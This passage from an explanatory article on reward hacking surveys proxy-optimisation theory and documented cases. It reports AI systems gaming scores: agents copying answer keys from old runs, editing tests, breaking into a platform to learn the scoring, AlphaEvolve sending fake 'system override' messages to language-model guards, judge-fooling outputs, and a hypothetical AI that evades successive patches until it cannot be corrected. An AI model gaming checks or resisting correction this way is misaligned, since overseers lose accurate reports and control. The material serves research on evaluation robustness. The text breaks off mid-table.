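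*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. If it holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves true utility lower than at the start. The highest true utility of any feasible state with *y* = 0 is 4.25. This is below the true utility at (3, 3), so the condition holds there, but it is not below the true utility at (2, 2), so the condition fails there. Neth finds the condition plausible for many real proxies. A university department that counts publications might gain from publishing more papers of slightly less significance, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance.

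The Actual Balance condition comes close to assuming its conclusion. Given that the optimiser will drive the omitted feature to its minimum, the condition adds little beyond the claim that this would be worse than the status quo. But designers can still use it to assess a proxy, by asking whether they would accept the lowest possible level of something the proxy omits in exchange for any achievable gain in what it includes.

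All these results describe only the state that optimisation approaches in the long run, not how fast it gets there or how much good it does on the way. An optimiser that stops early may never do the harm. Neth thinks the long run matters anyway, because developers train AI systems with a lot of optimisation pressure and will probably use more. He also uses the model to work out how much utility is worth giving up to measure the true objective. In his example, the best state has about 2.4 more utility than the state that maximises the proxy, so finding and maximising true utility is worthwhile if it uses up less than that.

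### When the evaluation omits some qualities

Omitted qualities need not fall to their minimum. A chatbot trained on human ratings still gets many facts right that no rater checks. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this by assuming that the AI has partly absorbed what its designers want. A task has *N* qualities, of which the evaluation covers only *K*, and the AI divides a limited amount of effort among all *N*, with diminishing returns. Quality *i* has weight *wᵢ* for the designers and *rᵢ* in the evaluation. The AI behaves as if an evaluated quality had weight *λrᵢ* + (1 − *λ*)*wᵢ* and an omitted one had weight (1 − *λ*)*wᵢ*, where *λ*, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the AI's behaviour.

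Wang and Huang prove that the AI puts less effort into every omitted quality than is best for the designers, and that the same effort could have produced more total value. For example, suppose two qualities matter equally, each yields the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one of them, with the correct weight. With *λ* = 0.5, the AI spends 80% of its effort on the evaluated quality and 20% on the other, although an even split would be best, and the total value is 5% below the maximum. With *λ* = 0.9, the loss is 23% and the omitted quality gets about 1% of the effort. As *λ* approaches 1, that effort approaches zero, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

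Wang and Huang present their theorem as an instance of a 1991 result in economics by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. With AI, developers can also inspect the reward. They could divide each quality's effective weight by its true weight to predict, before release, where the AI will do too much or too little. If raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, the reward will overweight user satisfaction relative to accuracy, and developers could predict flattery from the ratio. But the calculation requires the true weights, and designers use a proxy largely because they don't have them. Wang and Huang suggest estimating the weights from experts or user studies, but those estimates would be another proxy.

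They also argue that reward hacking gets worse without limit as an AI gains more tools. Tools can interact in pairs, so the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluation with five checks per tool would cover at most 50 of the 55 qualities for 10 tools and 500 of the 5,050 for 100 tools.

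The loss does not necessarily grow as coverage falls. The proof relies on distortion always increasing as coverage falls, which the main theorem does not establish. In an example with 100 equally important qualities, *λ* = 0.5 and square-root returns as before, suppose each evaluated quality has a weight of 1. The loss is then 5.1% when the evaluation covers 50 qualities and 0.5% when it covers one, because the AI still divides its effort correctly among the other 99. If the evaluation spreads a fixed total weight of 100 over the qualities it covers, the loss rises from 11% with 50 qualities to 80% with one. The harm therefore depends on both how many qualities the evaluation omits and how much reward it concentrates on those it covers.

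### Comparing every policy with every other

Maximising a proxy can do harm even without scarce resources or omitted features. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) assume neither and ask when a proxy would be safe whatever route the optimiser takes. They call a proxy *unhackable* if no policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true objective.

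Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but does less good. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The robot gets nothing for the kitchen, but no choice of rooms scores higher than another while doing less good.

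This no longer holds once randomised policies are allowed. Suppose one policy is to clean only the attic, and another is to clean the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten. The attic-only policy has a higher proxy value (1 against 0.9) but a lower true value (1 against 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment they consider, if an AI can use any stochastic policy (one that may choose actions at random), a pair of rewards is unhackable only in trivial cases. Either the two rewards rank all policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same value. The argument is simplest if the AI can randomly pick one of two policies at the start and stick to it. Mixing the best and worst policies in different proportions produces every value in between. If the two rewards place some other policy at different points on this scale, a mixture between those points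 will score higher than that policy on one reward and lower on the other, so the pair is hackable.

It doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal or only slightly random, because policies within those sets still vary continuously. For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues showed that there is an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does nor treats them all as equal. Their proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently become equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a second reward can only rank them the same way, the opposite way or as equals, so no such proxy exists.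 Even the corrected theorem is of limited practical use, because constructing the proxy starts from the true reward.

The impossibility result relies on a strict definition of unhackability. A proxy counts as hackable even if it disagrees with the true objective only slightly, or only about policies that no optimiser is likely to find. For example, a reward for clean dishes is hackable because a dish-washing robot would do more good by solving climate change, but would score badly on dishes. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem shows that designers can't rely on the proxy alone to rule out harm, but it provides little information about how likely harm is.

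### Worse than the reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what designers worry about. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy produces. This excludes rewards that nobody would choose as a stand-in, such as the negative of the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is a natural threshold because, below it, the designers would have done better to keep the reference policy.

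In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the true reward rises as total commute time falls. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed is a reasonable proxy. Self-driving cars that maximise it learn to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then flows freely, while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely.

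Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in four more settings. In one, an AI sets pandemic lockdown rules using a proxy that ignores political costs. In another, an AI doses insulin using a proxy that prioritises saving money. In the third, a language model is trained on a small reward model's scores, and a larger reward model's scores are treated as the true reward. In the last, a grid-world robot that should water tomatoes gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

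| Setting | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The proxy-trained policy did worse than the reference policy every time. The last column has a gap because the larger reward model could also be hacked under enough optimisation pressure. These results are good evidence that the definition fits recognised cases, but they aren't evidence that proxies usually fail this badly, because earlier researchers had already used the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations as examples of reward hacking.

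The definition makes the same comparison as Actual Balance. If the reference policy is to stay put, the optimiser that starts at (3, 3) is reward hacking and the one that starts at (2, 2) is not, even though both finish in the same state. If the reference policy is poor, an AI can fail to achieve most of what was possible and still not count as reward hacking.

### Why should the error go the wrong way?

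In his blog post *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Stuart Armstrong asks why people expect a proxy to fail in the harmful direction. Let *U* be a proxy and *V* a true objective that agrees with it in ordinary circumstances but falls when *U* gets very high. Another objective, *V′* = 2*U* − *V*, also agrees with *U* in ordinary circumstances, but where *V* falls as *U* rises, *V′* rises more than twice as fast as *U*. If *U* goes from 10 to 20 while *V* drops from 10 to 5, *V′* goes from 10 to 35. Someone whose true objective was *V′* would therefore do better than expected by maximising the same proxy.

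For every pair of proxy and true objective where maximising the proxy does harm, there is therefore a mirror-image pair where it does good. Maximising a proxy trivially does no more for the true objective than maximising that objective directly. The claim that it eventually makes things worse is substantive, and Armstrong concludes that anyone who expects this must know something particular about human values.

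Several commenters replied that *V′* contains *U*, so the two naturally rise together. One restated Goodhart's law as a kind of extremal failure, in which a correlation under ordinary circumstances is not in itself a reason to expect one far outside them. Gross domestic product (GDP) and human flourishing have no deeper connection, so by default their correlation should disappear at extremes. GDP and "twice GDP minus human flourishing" do have a deeper connection, because GDP is part of both. This seems right but incomplete. It explains why the correlation should vanish, but true utility ends up lower than today only if unfamiliar states of the world are also worse than the present one on average.

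Scarcity gives a more specific reason for the harm. If features compete for resources and each adds less value as it grows, maximising some at the expense of the rest eventually loses more value than it gains. Armstrong mentions the fragility of value as a possible explanation. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with introducing this use of "fragile" in 2009, to mean that optimising the world for a modified version of human values would leave it without value by the original standard. The paper places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work in the same tradition, because it gives conditions under which every proxy that misses one attribute is catastrophic.

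With increasing returns, the same process can be harmless. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested *V* = *X*² + *Y*, with *X* as the proxy. Suppose *X* + *Y* can be at most 5, neither can be negative, and the optimiser starts at (1, 4), where *V* is 5. Maximising *X* drives *Y* to zero, as the theorem predicts, but raises *V* to 25, the highest value possible. Practising a game's expert strategy while neglecting the beginner's strategy might work like this.

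### When a proxy is harmless

True utility is sometimes highest when a feature the proxy omits is at its minimum. Neth gives an example in which *x* + *y* can be at most 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. Each unit of *y* adds twice as much utility as the unit of *x* it replaces, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility. The optimiser has no incentive to lower an omitted feature that doesn't compete with anything the proxy counts, because lowering it frees no resources.

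A proxy is also safe if the optimiser can't change the features the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if those features stay fixed, and the proxy gives the other features the same value that true utility gives them at those fixed levels, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. With *y* fixed at 3, an optimiser that starts at (3, 3) stops at *x* = 3.58. True utility rises to 6.58, just short of the best possible 6.64. This is difficult in practice because designers would have to hold fixed a large set of features that they may never have listed.

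A small closed domain can protect those features even if nobody lists them. In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. An AI trained to maximise the score learns to play skilfully, and improves with more training. The score is a slightly flawed proxy because bricks further back are worth more points, so the AI tends to go for them first even if people would rather finish the round quickly. But the AI can only move the paddle. Unless the code has a bug, no sequence of paddle movements earns a high score by changing the world outside the game or doing anything else that people would seriously mind.

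Confining an AI to a game is not enough to make a proxy safe. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which the AI went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. The bad solution was available inside the game, so closing off the rest of the world did not help. Breakout is safe because the AI can do only a few things and the score is badly wrong for almost none of them, which leaves a very small attack surface. The beneficiary AI would be similarly safe if it could choose only from a fixed list of clear cases, but when it buys from an open market, other people can add options to that list.

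## How have AI systems and outside parties exploited real scores?

Most real scores are easier to exploit than the one in Breakout, because most of the systems they measure can write any text, and some can also run code and read files. The best-documented recent cases come from model training, automatic prompt revision, mathematical search and public rankings of chatbots.

### Legal responses without an answer

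Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an open language model with 8 billion parameters to sound like a lawyer, and measured the effect on its legal reasoning. The true objective was to give correct yes-or-no answers to questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The proxy was a weighted sum of three features of a response: its citations (weight 1), its legal jargon (0.7) and its length in words (0.3). It did not depend on whether the response contained an answer.

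After training, the model answered 20 new test questions from each of 16 tasks. Its accuracy fell on every task, reaching zero on nine. Overall accuracy fell from 50.0%, about what guessing would achieve, to 7.2%, while citations per response rose from 0.06 to 0.61 and average length from 107 words to 193.

Most responses no longer contained an answer that the grading program could find. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and training cut the share of responses that did so from 90% to 11%. About 35 responses still had the line, and 66% of those were correct, compared with 56% before training. The model might have kept its legal ability, but the sample is small, and on a separate set of 84 questions the trained model answered five and got one right.

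Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and offer a proof that never answering is optimal under such a proxy. The proof is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that a response can have the same citations, jargon and length with or without an answer line, in which case both versions get the same score. Never answering scores strictly higher only when the alternative includes some short answers.

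Another explanation, which fits the training logs at least as well, is that the model ran out of space before it reached the answer. It could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and was supposed to put the answer last, but the proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many of them were probably cut off. Sahoo and Shenk accept that they can't separate the two explanations without testing the model under a higher limit. Under either explanation, the proxy gave the model no reason to leave room for an answer.

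By step 45 of 476, accuracy on the 84 questions had already fallen to 33%, from 50% at step 15, although the logged KL divergence from the original model was only 0.007.

The study also shows how a monitor can fail to detect the problem. Sahoo and Shenk had designed a diagnostic, the Confidence Theater Score, to measure from 0 to 1 how lawyerly a response looks. It used the same three features as the proxy, but their scaling made it depend almost entirely on length. Its average rose from 0.84 before training to 0.98 after, when nearly every response scored close to 0.99 whether it was right or wrong. The diagnostic therefore could not pick out the bad responses, and its average was already so high before training that it would have given poor warning anyway.

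Two other measures did little better. A plausibility check on citations passed all 12 case names that Sahoo and Shenk extracted from the trained model's responses, but for a bare case name it required only that each party's name have at least three characters. Sahoo and Shenk also logged a "true reward" of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 test questions, this works out at an average of 0.10 before training and 0.035 after. The change is small despite the large collapse because guessing and not answering both average about zero.

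Sahoo and Shenk propose several fixes but did not test them. One is to reward correct answers. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 on the proxy and a typical response late in training scores about 1.0, so the reward for correctness would have to exceed about 2 for a short correct answer to score higher. They also suggest penalising missing answers, asking for the answer first, and counting only citations that appear in a case-law database. The results come from one model and one training run, so the size of the collapse may differ in other models or runs.

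### Prompts that exploit an AI judge

An optimiser can exploit a score without changing a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on commercial systems that review contracts, legal compliance and code. In these systems, one language model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt, and the system keeps the revisions that score higher. The score often comes from a judge that is also a language model.

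In one case, a system's true objective was to find defects in documents and explain them soundly. The proxy was the share of explanations that the judge accepted as equivalent to a human reviewer's. The judge weighted certain standard terms heavily, and the optimiser produced a prompt that made the system open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of these terms. The acceptance rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

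Wahi gives neither the precision nor the number of cases. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and no single total below 20 could produce both percentages, so the two rates probably cover different numbers of explanations. The jump is too big to dismiss, but its exact size means little. The system found defects as well as it had before, so this example is evidence of an attack on the metric rather than a decline in performance.

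A different fault did cause a decline. A program that turned reviewers' comments into labels marked some violations as compliant, including an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The system under test correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge counted this as a mistake. The optimiser then removed the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the system worse at its job.

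In one case, an optimiser rewrote the prompt of an AI judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The true objective was for the judge to rate code as human experts do, and the proxy was the average gap between its ratings and theirs. One revision replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the program that collected the ratings recorded each missing rating as a 3. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the experts' ratings than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the average gap shrank from 0.96 to 0.92. The system therefore chose the prompt without a rubric, and a person noticed the problem during an audit.

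Wahi also tried to improve the code judge by revising its prompt. With the original rubric, the judge matched the reference rating exactly for 25 of 54 code directories. After four rounds of changes, including tighter definitions and caps on the ratings of code with known defects, it matched 23. Making the judge write its reasons before its rating, with no change to the rubric, then raised the number to 28. Wahi concludes that constraining a judge works better than advising it. This is plausible, but the net gain over the original is three directories, and a language model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54.

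Judges make exploitable errors even when nobody optimises against them. A human expert gave 1 out of 5 for robustness to a program that would eventually run out of memory and crash, but one of Wahi's judges gave it 4. The judge also praised code in another program as "defensive", although that code silently discarded every error.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, measured how often such errors occur. Their agents handled simulated customer-service requests, and a program checked the final database to see whether each had succeeded. A judge with a generic rubric passed 17.3% of the failed attempts. With a rubric developed from attempts with known outcomes, the same judge still passed 11.5%, which leaves errors for an optimiser to exploit. That is a third fewer, though they describe it as roughly half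 as many, and the difference is only three attempts.

### Access to the answer key

A system can also exploit a score when it can reach the answers. In some of Wahi's early tests, the agents' workspace still held files from previous runs. The agents found the expected answer to the current case in those files and copied it word for word. They scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, but the score was 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools. Across six test sets, agents with access always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

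Wahi discovered the copying because one of the 47 cases had a wrong expected answer, which treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation. No agent that analysed the case honestly would have given that answer, but the agents had passed the case. Wahi now adds impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an audit. Agents that copied only some of the answers could still escape this check.

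*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents pass tests without solving the task. It alters programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written specification. An agent can then pass only by violating the specification, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognises the test inputs. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but it also makes honest work harder for agents. Because the altered tasks cannot be passed honestly, the 76% is weak evidence of how often GPT-5 would cheat on ordinary tasks.

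In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored rather than steal the answers. A party needs to know the scoring rule to find a proxy's weak spots, so the break-in resembles preparation for a metric attack more than the attack itself.

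### Loopholes in mathematical scores

AI systems can also exploit scores computed by fixed code instead of an AI judge. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write and revise programs, runs each program, and keeps those whose output scores well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the system on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several, but it also found loopholes in the scoring code.

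One problem is to find the lowest possible density of triangles (sets of three nodes that are all linked to each other) in a network with any given density of links. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks, each of which gives one point on a graph of triangle density against link density. Georgiev and colleagues joined neighbouring points with straight lines and used the area underneath as the score, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise.

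This is a problem only where the true minimum curve bulges upwards, because there a straight line between two achievable points runs below anything achievable. Similarly, the area under the curve *y* = √*x* between 0 and 1 is 2/3, but the area under a straight line between its ends is 1/2. AlphaEvolve spaced its networks so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and got a better score than the perfect solution.

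Georgiev and colleagues fixed the scoring so that it no longer gave credit for the space between points. The true curve never falls as links are added, and its slope never exceeds 3. The researchers therefore drew a flat line leftwards from each point and a line of slope 3 rightwards, and scored the area below all of these lines. That area can never be smaller than the area under the true curve, so AlphaEvolve could improve its score only by getting closer to the true curve. It then converged on the correct solution.

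AlphaEvolve also exploited a tolerance for rounding error. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve searched for a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance from it. Tao (2025), in the blog post *math discovery at scale*, recalls that the first version of the scoring code accepted distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the corners in almost the same place, so that their distances counted as equal.

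In the version Georgiev and colleagues describe, the code scales the polygon to a fixed size and divides the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. With a shortest side of 0.001, any error is multiplied by a million, so crowding the corners together no longer improves the score. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance from it, but none with four, so the earlier solutions that looked perfect had come entirely from the tolerance.

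Tao recommends using exact arithmetic where possible, and otherwise scoring anything uncertain as the worst case. The team followed this advice for the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can be moved round a corner in a corridor. A program that checks the shape only at certain moments might miss it passing through a wall in between, so the team counted only the parts that provably stay inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the known best area. In a three-dimensional version, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

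A system can also exploit a score by using information that the scoring setup makes available. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for a way to rank singularities, the points where a geometric shape is not smooth, as a procedure simplifies them step by step. In the first few runs, some candidates cheated by using quantities that depend on time, such as the number of certain objects the procedure had created so far. Such a ranking can track the number of steps taken without capturing anything about the singularity.

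A score becomes easier to exploit when it depends on a language model's answers. Georgiev and colleagues set up a game in which AlphaEvolve's programs earned money for identifying a hidden mathematical function. The programs could pay to ask simple questions of an "oracle", a cheap language model that knew the function and had been told not to reveal it. When a program asked in a certain way whether the function was periodic, the oracle sometimes stated the function in its reply, and the best programs came to be those that got it to do so fastest. The researchers then restricted the oracle to answering "yes" or "no". This stopped the leak, but the oracle often answered wrongly, and the programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

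In a second game, cheap language models played three guards who lie or tell the truth according to set rules, and the player had to find a $110 prize by asking two yes-or-no questions. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that is logically certain to win, but it earned only $83 on average because the convoluted questions confused the guards. Clearer wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve then tried messages telling the guards to disregard their roles, and a fake announcement of a system override earned the full $110. The exploit could outscore the correct strategy only because the guards made mistakes. If ordinary code had worked out their answers from the rules, the correct strategy would have earned the full prize, and the search would have had nothing left to gain after the first few minutes.

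### Chatbot benchmarks and leaderboards

Companies that develop chatbots have a commercial interest in their scores, so here the outside party is often the developer. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a chatbot can score highly without answering the question, on benchmarks where an AI judge compares its answers with those of a reference model. The true objective is to rank chatbots by how helpful they are, and the proxy is the share of comparisons that each one wins. The paper's "null model" ignored the question and always returned the same text, written to look like part of the judge's own instructions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it achieved a win rate of 86.5% after an adjustment for length. Rewording the judge's instructions and filtering out unusual text did not reliably stop it.

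Judges can fail on much simpler input. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges which compare an answer with a known solution often accept a response containing only a colon or an opening such as "Thought process:". They noticed this when a model they were training against such a judge began to produce little except these openings, so an optimiser had found the weakness before any attacker did. They then trained a new judge on 20,000 extra examples of empty openings, all labelled as wrong. The new judge was far more robust to that kind of input, but this does not show how it would handle other kinds of trick.

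Scores based on human judgement can also be exploited. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the one they prefer, and the votes determine a ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

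This is a commercial use of the optimizer's curse. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will overstate its model's quality by about 20 points on average. In practice the versions will differ in quality, so part of the advantage of testing many of them is real. Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena prohibit companies from withdrawing scores and limit the number of private versions. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

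### Three kinds of defect

Wahi, whose framework paper the discussion of over-optimisation drew on, distinguishes requirements that an evaluator leaves out from those it assesses incorrectly. Most of these cases involve one of those two defects or a third, badly drawn boundaries.

| What the score credited | Main defect |
|---|---|
| Legal-sounding text with no answer | Omitted requirement |
| Answers copied from old results | Omitted requirement |
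| Code that passes the tests but violates the specification | Omitted requirement |
| Rankings based on elapsed time | Omitted requirement |
| A default rating of 3 for a judge that gave none | Badly drawn boundary |
| Lines that run below anything achievable | Badly drawn boundary |
| Polygon corners in almost the same place | Badly drawn boundary |
| Explanations full of the judge's preferred terms | Judge's error |
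| One fixed text in reply to every question | Judge's error |
| A colon in place of a solution | Judge's error |

Some of these cases fit more than one category. The legal proxy omitted the answer, but the damage probably also depended on a boundary, the 256-token limit. The two AlphaEvolve games with language models are close to judge errors, although the models supplied information rather than grades. The deleted tax rules do not belong in the table, because the judge correctly applied a wrong label. The choice of the best of 27 versions does not belong either, because each individual score could be unbiased.

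The boundary cases most resemble the 0.5 cut-off in the beneficiary example, but in these cases nobody disputed where the boundary should have been once somebody had spotted the fault. Two distances should count as equal only if they are exactly equal, and a missing rating is not a 3. More careful code could therefore fix these scores, but it could not settle whether a borderline case is a beneficiary.

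## Why does penalising each known exploit tend to fail?

A penalty on one exploit lowers its score but leaves in place whatever made it score well. The optimiser tends to switch to a similar option that the penalty doesn't cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this in rounds. In round *i*, an AI maximises an objective *Uᵢ*, and the highest-scoring option within its reach, *Xᵢ*, is something its designers don't want. They add a penalty *Pᵢ* to exclude it, which gives a new objective *Uᵢ₊₁*, and the AI settles on acceptable behaviour. Later the AI becomes smarter and can consider more options. The highest-scoring of these, *Xᵢ₊₁*, is very similar to *Xᵢ* but just different enough to escape the penalty.

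Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. Then it becomes capable enough to think of giving people drugs. The programmers notice each plan before the AI carries it out, and add a penalty for it.

| What the AI plans | What the programmers then penalise |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Give them cocaine instead | The AI giving people any drug on the prohibited list |
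| Invent a happiness drug that isn't on the list | The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to give people heroin | Any machine forcing heroin on people |
| Pay humans to give people heroin | Anyone giving people such drugs against their will, with an exception for good psychiatric care |
| Run advertisements so that people choose heroin | AIs persuading humans to use drugs |

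After the sixth penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish, and all seems well. It then becomes too capable for the programmers to edit against its will. Next, it plans to alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, and to look after the twitching bodies.

The programmers in the story have favourable conditions, since they see every plan in time and can change the objective six times. Arbital grants that the story might end well if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and never deceived them, but advises against relying on that. The more practical worry is that every patch in the table worked when the programmers added it, so a developer who tested only the current system would see six successes.

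The beneficiary AI could go through similar rounds. If its designers penalise it for altering borderline cases, it can pay the owner to alter them. If they penalise it for buying altered cases, the owner can breed cases that score 0.51 from birth.

### What the argument assumes

One of Arbital's three preconditions for this failure is that the AI chooses options by their consequences, or by some other criterion that similar options can also meet. For example, cocaine meets the criterion that led the AI to heroin, so a search that would have found heroin will probably find cocaine when heroin is unavailable.

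The domain must also be so rich that nobody can be sure they have described every relevant option similar to the banned one. Noughts and crosses does not meet this condition. A program penalised for playing in the centre has no almost-central square to play instead, and anyone can confirm this by checking all nine squares.

Lastly, the designers must lack a complete definition of value for the domain. Chess players can't list all the winning moves, but the rules define exactly which final positions are wins, so a chess program that aims for those positions doesn't need endless patches to its objective.

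The last condition is the most open to dispute, because people often feel that "make people happy, but not in some weird worthless way" ought to be a simple instruction. Arbital replies that a short word can stand for a very complicated boundary. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules that poison people has no simple chemical description. If "worthless" is similar, a handful of labelled examples will not teach an AI where the boundary lies. (Armstrong has suggested that an AI could treat each patch as evidence of what its designers meant.)

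Language models weaken this reply somewhat. They have a usable concept of "poisonous", so telling one to avoid poisonous substances rules out far more than a hand-written list of chemicals would. But a learned concept is itself a proxy, and it may be accurate on ordinary cases but wrong on those that a hard search finds. How far the argument applies to such systems therefore depends on how accurate learned concepts remain under attack.

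### Christiano's reply

In a comment on Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted the argument but took it as a reason to reject a whole approach to building AI. He wrote that a system that maximises an explicit goal minus ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", so he thought it unlikely that anyone would build one. He regarded "do X but not Y" as just another ad hoc proxy. In his view, designers who want to maximise something they cannot explicitly define must build a system that doesn't maximise anything explicitly defined.

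Christiano wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed. One possible disagreement was over whether reasonable researchers would explore designs that work, or that fail for subtle reasons. Christiano expected that they would, and suspected that Yudkowsky doubted it. Christiano also thought that AI researchers who dismiss the problem may simply mean that advanced systems won't pursue explicitly represented goals.

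Yudkowsky thought the dispute was about whether the advanced systems that matter will choose actions by their consequences, or maximise anything over a rich space of options. He believed they would, and guessed that Christiano disagreed, because Christiano had proposed *approval-directed* agents, which choose the actions that an overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky bet that such agents would also maximise something over a rich space once somebody worked out their design in detail. If he is right, dropping the explicit goal does not remove the problem, because the agent's search can still find actions that the overseer wrongly approves of.

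Current practice partly supports both men. Developers mostly train chatbots on learned rewards rather than explicit definitions of a good answer, as Christiano would have hoped. But they also optimise those rewards hard and still add ad hoc terms. For example, Sahoo and Shenk proposed a penalty for missing answers after their legal model stopped giving any. Christiano seems right that patching an explicit goal is a poor plan for a very capable AI, but he seems to have been too optimistic in expecting people to stop patching for that reason.

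### Training against known attacks in Go

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is a test case for whether developers can repair a learned concept by training on examples where it fails. This should be easy in Go because KataGo plays far better than any human, its opponents can attack only with legal moves, and the rules define exactly who has won.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained only to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs can beat it. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe.

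The researchers knew of a simpler attack that exploited the way KataGo passes its turn, and they blocked it with a hard-coded rule. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the rule forbids KataGo to pass until it has no legal moves left outside its own territory. The rule made KataGo immune to the passing attack. The researchers had added it to force the adversary to find a more interesting attack, and the adversary learned the ring attack.

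KataGo's developer responded to the ring attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94% of games even without looking ahead. But *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that after further training against this version, the adversary won 47% of games, even when KataGo looked ahead enough to play at a superhuman level. The new attack still used a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of a corner.

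Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the first of these two, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind caused the weakness. The table shows a successful attack on each defence. "Visits" measure how much the defender searches before each move, and KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

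| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded passing rule | Ring | 95.7% | 4,096 |
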